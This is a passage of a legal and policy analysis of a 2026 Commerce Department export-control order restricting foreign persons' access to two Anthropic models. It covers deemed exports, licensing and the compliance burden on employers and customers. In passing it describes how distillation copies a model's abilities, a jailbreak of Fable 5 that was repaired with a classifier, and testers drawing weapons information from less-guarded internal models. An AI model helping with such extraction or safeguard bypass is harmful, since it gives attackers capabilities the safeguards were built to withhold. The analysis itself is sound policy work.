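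This argument has some support in the rule's text, which covers keys for using software and does not expressly require the customer to have a copy. But the rest of the paragraph discusses keys that accompany an export of the software, including what happens if BIS imposes a licence requirement after the "initial export". The rule therefore seems to be about a customer who already has the program and needs a code to run it. If it also covered accounts on a remote server, it would have reversed the 2014 opinion without mentioning it. Published accounts of Lutnick's letter do not suggest that he relied on this rule.

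### The exclusion of object code

Commerce faces another obstacle inside the United States, because the deemed-export rule does not cover object code. An American company can give a foreign student in Ohio a disc containing the object code of a working program without making a deemed export.

A student who uses a hosted model gets much less than one who is given a complete program. She cannot copy the model, take it home or run it after the company closes her account. It would be odd if the company needed a licence to let her use a model on its servers but not to give her a complete program.

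Commerce's best reply is that the exclusion of object code does not apply to the weights, because they are technology. That is correct, and it is why a foreign employee's access to the weights can be a deemed export. But it does not explain how someone who uses a hosted model without ever seeing its weights has received them.

The exclusion also doesn't cover object code sent abroad, so sending it from Ohio to Canada is an export like any other. The comparison therefore helps foreign users in the United States more than it helps users abroad.

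### Does distillation make access a release?

Harvard Law Review predicts that Commerce will argue that users can extract a model's abilities without seeing its weights. In distillation, a developer sends a model a huge number of questions, records the answers, and trains a second model to answer the same way. The second model has different weights but acquires some of the first one's abilities. Anthropic has often warned that foreign laboratories such as DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, distill its models.

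On this argument, the purpose of controlling a release is to keep foreigners from reproducing a sensitive item. If they can reproduce it through hosted access, that access gives them what a release would. A rule that protects the weights but lets a rival laboratory copy the model's capabilities would therefore fail to protect much of what matters to national security.

Harvard Law Review responds to the distillation argument by analogy to the object-code exclusion. Sharing object code does not count as a release, even though a skilled engineer can work backwards from it to something like the source code through a difficult and inefficient process. Giving someone access to a model, it argues, should likewise not count as a release just because they could distill it.

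The comparison between distilling a model and reverse engineering object code is persuasive but not conclusive, because BIS expressly excluded object code and has never excluded an AI model's answers. The comparison would also weaken if distillation proved much cheaper or more effective than reverse engineering. The 2016 rule provides a better reply, and it applies to users in every country. Under that rule, release depends on what a person has been shown, and a customer who could distil a model has so far been shown only some of its answers.

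Commerce could improve its argument by combining it with Rozenshtein's. When a laboratory collects millions of answers to train a new model, those answers together might be information necessary to develop an item. If so, they would be technology, and Anthropic would have exported them to the laboratory. Commerce would not need to claim that access alone is a release.

But this version would justify a much narrower order. It would cover bulk collection by people building their own models, but not a customer who asks about a dozen contracts a day. Anthropic could respond by limiting how many questions an account can ask and investigating suspicious patterns.

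### The Remote Access Security Act

The House passed the Remote Access Security Act on January 12, 2026. Under the bill, remote access would include a foreign person's access to an item under US jurisdiction through the internet or another network, according to a Congressional Research Service summary reproduced in Congress Docket's *Remote Access Security Act*. PolicySoup's *Remote Access Security Act* adds that ECRA's licensing and criminal provisions would apply to such access.

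The Senate referred the bill to its Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs, where it remained as of June 23, 2026. The Senate's own version, introduced on December 17, 2025, went to the same committee, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*.

Critics of the order see the bill as evidence that Commerce lacked the power it used. The bill, which 369 House members voted for, would have been largely unnecessary if ECRA already covered remote access. Rozenshtein writes that the House felt it needed to pass the bill because export controls had not traditionally applied to foreigners' use of American online software. Mayer Brown similarly calls the bill a legislative judgment that BIS would need more authority.

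The inference has limits, because Congress passed ECRA in 2018 and what one chamber believed in 2026 is weak evidence of what that law means. Legislators also pass bills to remove doubt about a power an agency may already have. Senator McCormick's office complained only that ECRA does not "explicitly" address remote access, which leaves open whether it does so implicitly.

Commerce can also point out that the EAR might not use all the power Congress gave it. Part 734 expressly defines only how far BIS has exercised its legal authority, not the limits of that authority. ECRA might therefore let BIS write a rule that treats some remote access as an export. But that would be an argument for changing the regulations. Section 744.22(b) is an existing regulation, so "export" and "release" have their existing meanings there.

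The bill is therefore weaker evidence than the text of the EAR and BIS's own explanations of it. It matters mainly because, if it became law, Commerce could regulate a foreigner's access to a hosted item without having to show that anyone had received the item. People could still dispute whether sending a question to a model "accesses" its weights, but the new wording would fit hosted models much better than "release" does.

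### Is a widely offered model "published"?

Even if using a model were an export, Anthropic might argue that Fable 5 was outside the EAR because it was available to the public. Section 734.7 excludes unclassified technology and software made available "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Its examples include public libraries, open conferences, websites, and subscriptions open to any buyer. Harvard Law Review calls this a "plausible out" for Anthropic, which sold Fable 5 to the general public.

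A serious weakness in the argument is that the exclusion applies to technology or software the public can obtain, and subscribers to Fable 5 cannot obtain its weights or code. They receive only the model's answers, unlike newspaper subscribers, who receive the newspaper itself. They also cannot pass the model on, so it is hard to describe it as free of restrictions on further dissemination. BIS explained in 2016 that copyright does not count as such a restriction, but Anthropic prevents copying by keeping the weights secret rather than by relying on copyright.

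When BIS discussed a related exclusion for "non-proprietary" descriptions of systems, it suggested asking whether the owner would readily share the technology with competitors. Anthropic would not give its model weights to OpenAI, so by this rough test the weights are subject to the EAR. Mythos 5 is an even clearer case because Anthropic offered it only to selected organisations.

The exclusion for published information might cover some of a model's answers. If a user posts an answer on a public website, it becomes published information. A private reply to one customer doesn't count as published just because other customers could have asked the same question.

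The EAR's exclusion for published material does protect open-weight models, since section 734.7 expressly mentions posting on public websites. One commenter called internet posting a "loophole" in 2016, but BIS confirmed that published technology and software are not subject to the EAR. The exclusion has exceptions for some encryption software and for files that a machine can use to make a gun, but none for AI models.

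As a result, BIS oddly has authority over the weights of a dangerous model that a company keeps on its own servers, where it can refuse requests and close accounts, but not over the weights of the same model once the company has released them to everyone. BIS would have to act before the weights were online, and even then the developer might invoke another exclusion, for the results of fundamental research that the researchers intend and are free to publish. Anthropic could not have used that exclusion for Fable 5, because under a note to section 734.8, research results become subject to the EAR once a company decides to keep them proprietary.

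## Who is a foreign person, and what is a deemed export?

Lutnick's June 12 order applied to every "foreign person", including those living and working in the United States. The term depends on immigration status as well as nationality. A Chinese citizen with a US green card is not a foreign person, while a Canadian working in Seattle on a temporary visa is. When BIS restricts a technology for only some countries, a company must also work out which country each foreign person counts as belonging to.

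### The legal definition

Under the US Code, a foreign person is any individual who is not a US citizen, a lawful permanent resident (a green-card holder) or a "protected individual" under immigration law. The definition in section 772.1 of the EAR is almost identical, and BIS notes there that "foreign national" means the same thing. According to BIS's pre-2013 *Deemed Export FAQs*, protected individuals include refugees and people with asylum.

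Almost everyone else from abroad is a foreign person, including tourists, students, visiting scholars, airline crews and diplomats. The definition makes no exception for long residence, so an engineer who has spent 12 years in California on temporary visas is still a foreign person. Someone whose asylum application is still pending is also a foreign person.

A foreign person can also be a company, partnership or other group that is neither incorporated in the United States nor organised to do business there. International organisations and foreign governments are foreign persons too, so a foreign embassy in Washington counts as one despite its location.

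The definition does not mention ownership, so going by the text alone, a Delaware company with a Chinese parent is not a foreign person. Sending controlled technology to the parent in Shanghai would still be an export, and releasing it to a foreign engineer in the Delaware office would be a deemed export. Under the June order, an American company could therefore be a lawful customer even though some of its employees were not lawful users. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, warned that deemed exports could also happen indirectly, if a foreign employee used an internal tool that passed requests to one of the models.

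Someone can be both a "United States person" and a foreign person under ECRA, because its definition of a US person for export controls includes "any person in the United States". An Indian engineer on a work visa in Texas, for example, is both. Her employer may need a licence to show her controlled technology, and she must also obey the limits on what US persons may do for foreign military intelligence services.

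### Which country counts?

Under BIS's *§ 734.13 Export*, a release to a foreign person in the United States counts as an export to that person's "most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency". An employer needs a licence for the release only if it would need one to send the same technology to that country. Suppose a factory in Texas has drawings that require a licence for China but not for Brazil. It can show them to a Brazilian engineer without a licence, but not to a Chinese engineer on a work visa.

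BIS does not regulate hiring, so the factory can employ the Chinese engineer straight away. It has to apply for a licence only if the job involves the drawings.

A person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency decides which nationality counts. A Chinese citizen who becomes a permanent resident of Britain therefore counts as British, even if he keeps his Chinese passport, and a British citizen who later becomes a permanent resident of China counts as Chinese. If someone's status is uncertain, perhaps because of a possible connection to a missile programme, BIS advises employers to ask the agency for a decision, which it bases on the person's family, professional, financial and employment ties.

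A foreign person's employer abroad can also affect whether a release requires a licence. BIS gives the example of an American company hiring an Indian citizen who once worked for an Indian organisation on the Entity List. If he has left that organisation, the company can treat him like any other Indian citizen. But if he is only on sabbatical, BIS treats a release to him as a release to the organisation, which can require a licence even for technology not otherwise controlled for India.

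The State Department's rules for weapons, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), use a stricter test of nationality. Their definition of a foreign person, in eCFR's *§ 120.63 Foreign person*, is similar and also excludes permanent residents and protected individuals. But releasing technical data to a foreign person counts as an export to every country where that person "has held or holds citizenship or holds permanent residency", according to the text reproduced by CustomsMobile.

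A woman who lost her Chinese citizenship when she became Canadian counts only as Canadian under the EAR. Under the ITAR, showing her technical data about a weapon is an export to both Canada and China. The ITAR test makes it harder to avoid a restriction by acquiring a new nationality, but it also affects people who left a country decades ago. The EAR test is easier for employers to apply, although it lets a recent residence permit outweigh lifelong ties to another country.

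### Releases outside the United States

The EAR also restrict some releases by foreign companies. If a German company lawfully receives controlled American technology and shows it to an Indian engineer in Munich, that is a deemed reexport to India under BIS's *§ 734.14 Reexport*. Showing it to a German colleague there is not. According to BIS's *Deemed exports*, the German company is responsible for obtaining any licence it needs.

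BIS softened this rule in 2016 by adding section 734.20, which put guidance from 2013 into the regulations, according to BIS's *Deemed Reexport Guidance*. Under BIS's *§ 734.20 Activities that are not deemed reexports*, a foreign company that has authorisation to receive a technology can share it in several situations without making a deemed reexport:

- The company knows that the technology could go to the employee's own country without a licence or under a licence exception.
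- The employee is a permanent and regular employee, holds only the nationality of countries in Country Group A:5, which consists mostly of close US allies, and receives the technology in one of those countries or the United States.
- The employee is a permanent and regular employee from elsewhere, and the company has effective procedures against diversion and meets one of six further conditions. One is that the employee has a security clearance from the host government. Another is that the company has screened the employee for "substantive contacts" with countries under a US arms embargo.

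Substantive contacts include regular travel to such a country, business relationships or a home there, and a salary from there. BIS presumes that an employee with these contacts poses a risk of diversion, but nationality alone does not bar anyone.

American employers have no equivalent rule. A company in California may need a licence to show a technology to a Chinese engineer on a work visa, while its German partner can show the same technology to a Chinese engineer in Munich after screening her with questions about her travel, property and income. The difference is hard to justify on security grounds, since the California company could ask the same questions.

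Section 734.20 would not have helped foreign companies under the June order. It applies only to a company that is already authorised to receive the technology, and the order required a licence for every foreign company.

### How the rule developed

The Commerce Department added the deemed-export rule to its regulations in 1994. Before then, showing technology to a foreigner in the United States generally counted as an export only if the person sharing it knew or intended that it would go abroad. The new rule removed that condition. The University of Washington's *Deemed Export Rule* preserves the rule's older wording, which treated a release as an export to the recipient's "home country or countries" without explaining which country counted for someone with two nationalities.

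In 2004 the department's Inspector General, who audits its work, recommended two ways of tightening the rule. One was to use a person's country of birth, so that a Canadian citizen born in Iran would count as Iranian. This would have stopped people from escaping a restriction by changing citizenship. But it would also have treated someone who left Iran as a baby the same as someone who had just arrived from there.

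The Inspector General's other recommendation was that technology should count as "use" technology if it covers any one of the six activities in the definition. In BIS's view, it must cover all six. A laboratory could therefore teach a foreign student to operate a controlled instrument without a licence, as long as it did not also teach her all of the other five activities, which are installing, maintaining, repairing, overhauling and refurbishing it.

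BIS asked for comments on both ideas in 2005. Universities objected that they would have to check the nationality of everyone who used ordinary research equipment, and BIS dropped both in 2006. The next year, an advisory committee suggested considering a person's country of birth, earlier residence and activities together. BIS kept its test of most recent citizenship or residency and wrote it into the regulations in 2016.

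The 2016 changes also narrowed what counts as a release. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), a person who had gained knowledge or experience in the United States could release technology by applying it abroad. BIS's current guidelines mention only inspection and oral or written exchanges.

Auditors also questioned whether BIS was enforcing the rule. In 2002 Congress's Government Accountability Office (GAO) recommended that the department monitor whether employers were obeying the security conditions in deemed-export licences. In 2011 the GAO found that the department still had no programme for doing so, according to *Management Alert* (Scott 2023), a warning from the Inspector General's office. In 2022 the GAO found that BIS had not fully assessed the risk of unauthorised releases at universities. A senior BIS official told Scott that BIS had since carried out the 2002 recommendations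 and all but one of the 2022 recommendations, but Scott's office did not check this.

### Congress put the rule in the statute

Section 4801(3)(B) of ECRA makes a release to a foreign person in the United States an export, and section 4801(9)(B) makes a release to a foreign person abroad a reexport. Some commentary on the June order understates Congress's role by treating deemed exports as BIS's own invention. Harvard Law Review, for example, writes that Congress appeared to ratify BIS's definition "through legislative acquiescence", which means by leaving it alone.

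Other parts of ECRA support the same conclusion. Section 4813 requires the Secretary of Commerce to prohibit unauthorised exports of controlled items, including to foreign persons in the United States. Section 4812 directs the President to prevent unauthorised technology transfers to these persons, "particularly with respect to countries that may pose a significant threat" to national security. That wording prioritises these countries but does not limit controls to them.

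The argument that BIS has no power over releases inside the United States was stronger before ECRA was enacted in 2018. The Export Administration Act of 1979 counted a domestic transfer as an export only in narrower cases, such as a transfer to the embassy of a controlled country or to someone the exporter knew would pass the item to an unauthorised recipient. A company can still argue that it released nothing, as Anthropic could about hosted access, but it would now struggle to dispute BIS's power over domestic releases.

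The regulations still determine which country a person is treated as belonging to. Their test, most recent citizenship or residency, is not in ECRA, so BIS could probably adopt another, such as country of birth, without a new law.

### The exemption for chip technology

BIS does not always use its power over deemed exports. In October 2022 it restricted exports to China of advanced chips, chipmaking equipment and related technology, but excluded deemed exports and deemed reexports from those licence requirements. An American chip company therefore did not need a licence under the new rules to show this technology to Chinese employees in the United States.

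BIS officials said that the national security benefits of access to foreign talent outweighed the risk that Chinese employees would unlawfully transfer the technology. They also thought that companies had good reason to protect the technology, since a leak could ruin them. Scott warned that the exclusion might let China obtain technology the rules were meant to keep from it. BIS then asked for public comments, which generally supported the exclusion. Commenters wrote that requiring licences would interfere with recruitment, force out experienced employees and disrupt planning.

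BIS kept the exclusion. In *BIS' Export License Approval Process Reduces Risk of Threats*, Scott (2024) objected that BIS had no programme to check whether companies' internal safeguards worked, but did not dispute the decision. BIS agreed to take further steps to reduce the risk.

In June 2026 Commerce did the opposite for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, requiring a licence for deemed exports to people of every foreign nationality. Commerce could reasonably treat Anthropic's customers differently from a chip company's employees, because the chip company chooses its employees and can supervise them, while Anthropic sold Fable 5 to the public. But that difference does not apply to Anthropic's own engineers. Anthropic had at least as much reason to protect its model weights as a chipmaker has to protect its designs. Lutnick did not explain in the published parts of his letters why the earlier reasoning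 about foreign talent no longer applied.

### Five people under two controls

Suppose BIS requires a licence to send a certain model's weights to China or Russia, but to no other country. An American company wants to give the weights to five people. Claire, the Canadian from the earlier example, is in Toronto, and the others are in the United States:

- Wei is a Chinese citizen with a US green card.
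- Arjun is an Indian citizen on a US work visa who later gained permanent residency in Britain.
- Irina is a Russian citizen to whom the United States has granted asylum.
- Daniel is a US citizen who also has a Russian passport.

The table compares this ordinary control with the June order, assuming for the second column that the model is Fable 5.

| Person | Licence needed under a control on China and Russia? | Licence needed under the June 2026 order? |
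|---|---|---|
| Claire, Canadian in Toronto | No | Yes |
| Wei, Chinese citizen with a green card | No | No |
| Arjun, Indian citizen with British residency | No | Yes |
| Irina, Russian with asylum | No | No |
| Daniel, US citizen with a Russian passport | No | No |

Sending the weights to Claire is an ordinary export to Canada, which only the June order restricted. If the company gave her hosted access instead, she would need a licence under the June order only if that access counts as an export.

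Wei, Irina and Daniel are not foreign persons. Under BIS's *§ 734.18 Activities that are not exports, reexports, or transfers*, sending technology between people in the United States is not an export if the recipient is not a foreign person. The company therefore does not need to determine their nationalities. It does not matter if Daniel acquired his Russian passport after his American one, because the test of most recent citizenship applies only to foreign persons.

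Arjun is a foreign person whose British residency is more recent than his Indian citizenship. BIS describes a nearly identical case in its FAQs and treats such a person as British for as long as he keeps his residency, even when he is in the United States. Counting him as Indian would not change the result here, but it would if BIS required a licence for India and not for Britain.

A different immigration status would change these results. If Wei had a work visa instead of a green card, the company would need a licence under both controls, because the release would be a deemed export to China. The same would be true of Irina if her asylum application were still pending, except that the deemed export would be to Russia.

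If Wei took the weights to Shanghai on a laptop, that would be an actual export to China, whatever his immigration status. The June order covered exports "to any destination worldwide", so on a literal reading even Daniel would have needed a licence to take the weights to Paris.

Of these five people, the June order affected only Claire and Arjun, neither of whom has any known connection to China or Russia. Commerce could not have used the deemed-export rule to restrict the other three, because Congress had excluded them from the definition of a foreign person.

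### Applying for a deemed-export licence

A company applies through SNAP-R, BIS's online licensing system. According to BIS's *Guidelines for Preparing Export License Applications Involving Foreign Persons* (2024), each application can name only one foreign person, so a company with 20 affected employees must file 20. BIS returns any application that names more than one person.

The company uploads the employee's passport, visa and work authorisation. It must also submit:

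- a letter that describes the technology, where the employee will work and what he or she will do with it;
- a résumé covering education, jobs, research and military service, with an explanation of any gaps;
- a technology control plan, which sets out how the company will keep the technology from people without permission to receive it.

The résumé must include the employee's place of birth and any other citizenships. BIS uses the résumé to judge the risk that someone will divert the technology, but birthplace and other citizenships do not decide which country the release counts as an export to.

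Applicants must identify the technology by its ECCN and "not by trade name". This would have been difficult for Anthropic, because Lutnick's letter named two products and published accounts of the letter mention no ECCN.

BIS's general policy is to approve a deemed-export application if there is no unacceptable risk of diversion and the company accepts the conditions. It also considers the licensing policy for the technology, which under section 744.22 is a presumption of denial.

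The company must usually report to BIS once a year on whether the employee's job or immigration status has changed. The employee certifies in writing that they understand the licence and will get any authorisation the EAR require before passing on the technology. The company must have procedures to enforce the licence conditions. The licence is valid only while the employee has a valid visa and permission to work, and is no longer needed once the employee receives a green card.

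By law, BIS must decide an application or refer it to the President within 90 days. *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that BIS has nine days for its first review, and any other agencies it consults then have 30 days to make a recommendation. If the agencies disagree, the application goes to interagency committees. The clock stops only in a few situations, such as when BIS waits for the applicant to answer a question.

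BIS's annual reports give overall licensing figures but no separate totals for deemed exports. BIS processed 37,943 applications in fiscal year 2023, in an average of 38 days, according to its *Annual Report to Congress* for that year. It approved 85%, returned 13% without action and denied 2%. The fiscal year 2025 report gives a total of about 30,500 applications for calendar year 2025, with an average processing time of 62 days.

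BIS called its 2025 work expeditious, noting that the average processing time was well below the 90-day limit despite a 43-day government shutdown. But a July 2026 letter to BIS, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), cited reports that BIS was holding routine applications indefinitely and linked the delays to the loss of roughly 20% of the Commerce Department's staff. Even at the 2025 average, BIS would not have decided an application filed on June 12 until mid-August, about six weeks after Lutnick withdrew the order.

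## What happens to foreign employees and customers?

While BIS considers a deemed-export application, the employer has to keep the employee from accessing the controlled technology. An engineer at an AI company could lose access to the model she works on. Customers pose a different problem because a provider usually does not know their citizenship.

### Which jobs would need a licence?

If BIS controls only a model's weights and source code, the licence requirement affects people who can copy or inspect them. These include the engineers who train the model, the staff who move its files between data centres, and researchers who study how the weights produce answers. A sales manager who is a foreign person and only uses the finished model through a chat window would not need a licence, although he would have needed one under the June order as Commerce seems to have understood it.

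Testers are a harder case because, according to Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, testing an unreleased model can itself release controlled information to them. A tester who asks a model how to make a chemical weapon may get a real explanation, especially because internal versions usually have fewer safeguards than public ones.

Defence contractors and chipmakers have long used technology control plans, which can include a record of who opened which file. That is not enough for an AI company, because a model can write controlled information that no file contained. Just Security therefore recommends recording what employees ask internal models and what the models answer. It also recommends stricter background checks for more sensitive access:

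- For most employees, the company would check only immigration status and government lists of restricted parties.
- For people who use unreleased models or run weapons and hacking tests, it would also look into foreign travel, contacts and business ties.
- For the few who can move the weights or disable a model's safeguards, it would carry out the most rigorous checks and keep repeating them.

Some employees would still need licences. The EAR have exceptions for nationals of certain partner countries but no comparable one for Chinese nationals, and China is the largest source of foreign-trained elite AI researchers. A company might also have to keep Chinese employees out of some weapons-related tests, because the State Department's policy is to refuse them licences under the ITAR.

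Even a good control plan would not have exempted anyone from the June order.

### How many employees are foreign persons?

Nobody outside the companies knows how many of their employees are foreign persons. The best-known figure, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, is that roughly 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States were foreign-born or foreign-educated as of July 2023. But that group includes naturalised citizens, green-card holders and Americans who studied abroad, none of whom are foreign persons.

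Graylin and Rosenwasser write in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (2026) that up to 70% of technical staff at the leading AI companies are foreign-born, and conclude that a ban on foreign nationals locks out most of these companies' engineers. That does not follow, because many foreign-born engineers may be citizens or permanent residents. Since almost every foreign person was born abroad, 70% is better read as a ceiling on the share of technical staff who are foreign persons.

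Economic Innovation Group's *H-1B Workers are Critical for AI Dominance* estimates a much lower share: people on H-1B visas, the main US work visa for skilled foreigners, make up 4.3% of the country's AI workforce. This understates the number of foreign persons because it leaves out people on other visas and graduates working on student permits. It also covers all AI jobs, while the 70% figure is about leading researchers.

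Foreigners are probably a larger share of the most specialised staff. *Mapping the Institutional Pipeline for Global AI Talent* (Fry and Glennon, 2025) tracks 1,757 people who earned AI doctorates from top US programmes. More than half were immigrants, judging by where they took their first degree, and the immigrants were more likely to join top AI companies. The study does not show how many later became citizens or permanent residents.

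Recent visa applications suggest that AI companies are seeking more foreign staff. Business Today's *Why AI firms like Anthropic, OpenAI are filing for more H-1B visas* (2026) reports that Anthropic's certified H-1B applications rose from 10 in the second quarter of 2025 to 59 a year later, and OpenAI's from 20 to 63.

### Who could repair Fable 5?

Anthropic responded to the jailbreak by training a new classifier. Engineers doing this kind of work have to try the technique on the model, train the classifier to recognise it, and then try the technique again.

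Suppose Arjun, the Indian citizen with British residency from the earlier example, had helped to build Fable 5's safeguards. From the evening of June 12, he would have needed a licence from BIS to use the model he was supposed to repair. Replacing him might have been difficult, because Anthropic had already moved staff from other teams in the month before the release to double the number of people working on these safeguards. In its account of the repair, Anthropic does not say how many of them were foreign or whether losing them slowed the work.

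The June 26 exemption let Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 but not Fable 5. Arjun could therefore have resumed studying how the jailbreak worked on the model underlying both products. Testing the repaired product would have been legally risky, because adding the new classifier to Mythos 5 might have turned it into a version of Fable 5. The published text of the letter does not define the boundary between the two models.

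The exemption was more useful to the trusted partners. An American bank on the approved list could let an Indian analyst in New York and a British engineer in London use Mythos 5 without checking their nationalities. But the wording covered "foreign national employees", which does not obviously include contractors. The exemption also didn't help banks that were just as careful but not on the list.

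A wider exemption had a precedent. The Biden administration's January 2025 controls on model weights excluded deemed exports to permanent, regular employees of companies headquartered in a favoured group of countries, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. Even before the June order, Trump administration officials had discussed barring foreign employees of US AI companies from frontier models, but industry opposition kept the idea out of the June executive order, according to a report in The Information cited by Just Security.

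### Can a company just hire Americans?

A company that fears another order might hire only US citizens, but that would probably be illegal. Section 1324b of title 8 of the U.S. Code forbids most employers from discriminating by citizenship status in hiring or firing. It protects citizens, refugees, people with asylum and most green-card holders. It makes an exception where a law, regulation, executive order or government contract requires the discrimination.

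Export controls do not normally trigger that exception. The Justice Department (2024) explains in a fact sheet that the EAR and the ITAR contain no hiring requirements, including any to reserve jobs for citizens. Even the June order, which restricted whom Anthropic could give access to, did not restrict whom it could employ.

Export law borrows its definition of a protected person from section 1324b, which reduces the conflict between the two bodies of law. Wei, the Chinese citizen with a green card, is not a foreign person, so his employer has no export-control reason to treat him differently from an American. Arjun, who is on a work visa, is a foreign person, and the ban on citizenship discrimination does not protect him. He can still complain if an employer treats him worse because of his national origin, for example by restricting Indian engineers but not Canadian ones when the order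 covers both.

Employers' usual mistake is to treat someone like Wei as if he were Arjun. In April 2023, General Motors agreed to pay $365,000 to settle Justice Department claims that it had discriminated while trying to comply with export controls. It had required permanent residents to show foreign passports as a condition of employment. National Law Review's *DOJ Issues Guidance Avoiding Immigration-Related Discrimination* reports that the company had to end this requirement, revise its practices and train its staff. The settlement also required it to keep its export checks separate from its checks on whether new employees may work in the United States.

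An AI company can therefore ask whether an employee is a foreign person, but it must be careful about which documents it demands, from whom and when. Deeper background checks raise further problems in California, where most leading AI companies have their headquarters. An employer there that hires an outside investigator must describe the inquiry to the employee, get written permission and offer a copy of the report. An expert on economic espionage told a Senate committee that these requirements can prevent checks for foreign influence, because a company would not want to show a suspected spy its findings. A presidential memorandum issued a week before the June order listed vetting among the kinds of help that security agencies may offer AI companies. If the agencies did the checking, they could keep the sensitive details to themselves and give the company only a recommendation.

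### Why account data does not show citizenship

Companies meet their employees and see their work permits, but they know far less about most of their customers. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* lists the information the company collects, including a name, email address, phone number, payment details and a location estimated from the user's internet connection.

A phone number, bank card or internet address doesn't establish citizenship. A Canadian on a work visa in Seattle may have American ones, while an American living in Berlin may have German ones. A location check would let the Canadian in and keep the American out, although the June order required a licence for the Canadian's access and left the American's status unclear. Many people also use software that hides their location.

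An ordinary identity check would not reliably show who is a foreign person either. Anthropic already asks some users for a physical government document and a selfie, which an outside company, Persona, collects and holds. But foreigners can hold American driving licences. A passport is better evidence, but Wei's Chinese passport would make him look like a foreign person, and Irina's Russian passport would do the same for her, even though she has asylum in the United States. To apply the legal definition correctly, Anthropic would have to accept passports, birth certificates, naturalisation papers, green cards and proof of refugee status or asylum. It would also have to detect forgeries and stop people from lending out approved accounts.

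Anthropic's privacy policy update does not appear to have been a response to the order. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) wrote that the update allowed Anthropic to collect citizenship and nationality data, "presumably" to comply with the order. But Anthropic published the new policy on June 8, four days before the order, according to PPC Land's *Anthropic's new privacy policy adds biometric checks to Claude accounts*, although it took effect only on July 8.

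The new clause lets Anthropic ask users to verify their "age or identity". The text reproduced by ConductAtlas covers identity document images, photographs or videos, and facial measurements. A passport image would reveal the user's nationality, but Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* does not mention checking citizenship as a purpose. The changes also apply only to consumer accounts, so they would not have helped Anthropic sort its business customers' employees by nationality.

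Anthropic also changed its separate identity-verification policy on June 17, during the shutdown. Thariq Shihipar, an Anthropic employee, said the change concerned appeals by a small group of users with flagged accounts and was "unrelated to the Fable or Mythos rollout" (TechCrunch, 2026).

### Customers with foreign staff

Business customers complicate matters further because one account can serve many people. Legion LegalTech, the company that sued over the June order, was building Fable 5 into software that drafts documents and manages legal cases. It had a contract for access to the model and employed Canadian developers who worked from Canada, according to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*.

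Even if Anthropic had been able to keep Fable 5 running for Americans, Legion's developers in Canada could not have used it without a licence, so the company would have had to move their work to American colleagues or switch to another model. Anthropic could not have enforced this restriction by itself, since requests from Legion's software do not necessarily identify the person behind them. Legion would have had to check its staff, and perhaps its foreign clients, whose questions could also reach Fable 5 through its product.

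A larger company might have trouble finding every connection to a restricted model. Greenberg Traurig advised businesses to look for programs that switch automatically to the newest model, backup systems that call a restricted one, and suppliers that pass requests on. It also advised them to record when they cut off access and which model they used instead. Claude Opus 4.8 remained available throughout, so many customers could keep working. But a business that changes models may have to repeat its tests and check its promises to clients.

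### Could BIS process that many licences?

BIS could probably handle applications for employees in sensitive jobs. If five AI companies each had 500 foreign employees who needed a licence, and each person required one application, the companies would file 2,500 applications. That is about 8% of the roughly 30,500 that BIS processed in 2025. They would add noticeably to its workload, and the cases are difficult to review.

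BIS could not license consumers individually. Anthropic is thought to have tens of millions of users a month. If even one million were foreign persons who each needed a separate decision, BIS would take nearly 33 years to process them at its 2025 pace, even if it did nothing else. It would have to approve whole categories of users or organisations instead, much as Lutnick did on June 26.

Most of the slowdown in licence processing at the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) since 2023 came before 2025, although critics blame the Trump administration for that year's long processing times. BIS puts the 2024 average at 60 days, only two days shorter than in 2025. Some applications take far longer than average. A US-China Business Council (2026) survey of its members found that some had been pending for one to two years, and only 30% of respondents thought BIS largely or moderately kept to its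 procedures and timelines. Companies that trade with China probably face harder reviews than most, but exports to allies have been delayed too. Licences for chips going to countries such as Canada, Japan and Britain took an average of 76 days in the first half of 2025, according to industry data in Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department* (2026).

It is less clear how many people BIS has to do the work. In a July letter published by the Senate Banking Committee, Senator Elizabeth Warren cited staff losses for the whole Commerce Department and asked how many people had left BIS itself. Congress's auditors found in 2025 that BIS had not drawn up a long-term staffing plan since 2016, although its workload had grown significantly (Export Compliance Daily, *BIS Needs Better Communication About Export Licenses With Other Agencies, GAO Says*, 2025). BIS reports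 a large increase in enforcement staff in 2026, but those staff do not review licences.

### When are these costs worth accepting?

One argument for accepting restrictions on foreign employees and customers is that restricting a safe model would do less harm than failing to restrict a dangerous one. If Commerce restricts a safe model, engineers lose some weeks of work and customers use an older model. If it fails to restrict a dangerous one, a foreign intelligence service might obtain a tool for breaking into banks or power grids. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Graylin and Rosenwasser oppose export controls on deployed models, but they accept that a model whose safeguards have failed could give an attacker a real advantage.

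A crude rule based on immigration status is also faster to apply. A company can look up its employees' status in a day, while a proper investigation of their foreign ties may take months. A foreign government may also be able to threaten an employee's relatives at home, which the company could not learn from the employee's own record. On this view, it is reasonable to suspend everyone in a risky group first and readmit people as the company clears them.

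This argument is strongest for the few employees who can copy the weights, and weaker for customers, whose accounts the provider can close. It also doesn't justify excluding the people repairing the safeguards, since their absence could prolong the danger. Commerce could have let them work under supervision from the start, as it effectively did for Mythos 5 two weeks later.

A suspension also does more harm the longer it lasts. Few engineers would leave the country over a two-week suspension, but a researcher who expects to be shut out of the best models for years has a good reason to work for a foreign competitor. The benefit meanwhile shrinks, because the company can use the time to check its staff and repair the model. A short suspension therefore requires much less evidence of danger than an order that applies "until further notice".

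## What evidence about a model's capabilities is needed?

Section 4817 of ECRA covers technologies "essential to the national security", and section 744.22(b) of the EAR requires an "unacceptable risk" that an item will reach foreign military intelligence. Neither sets a technical threshold, such as a test score or level of hacking ability, so Commerce has to judge whether the evidence is strong enough.

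To support the June order under section 744.22(b), an evidence file would have to answer four questions:

- What can the model do when its safeguards are off?
- How much does that add to what a skilled attacker could do anyway?
- Do the safeguards keep the dangerous abilities from ordinary users?
- How would a military-intelligence organisation in one of the listed countries get access?

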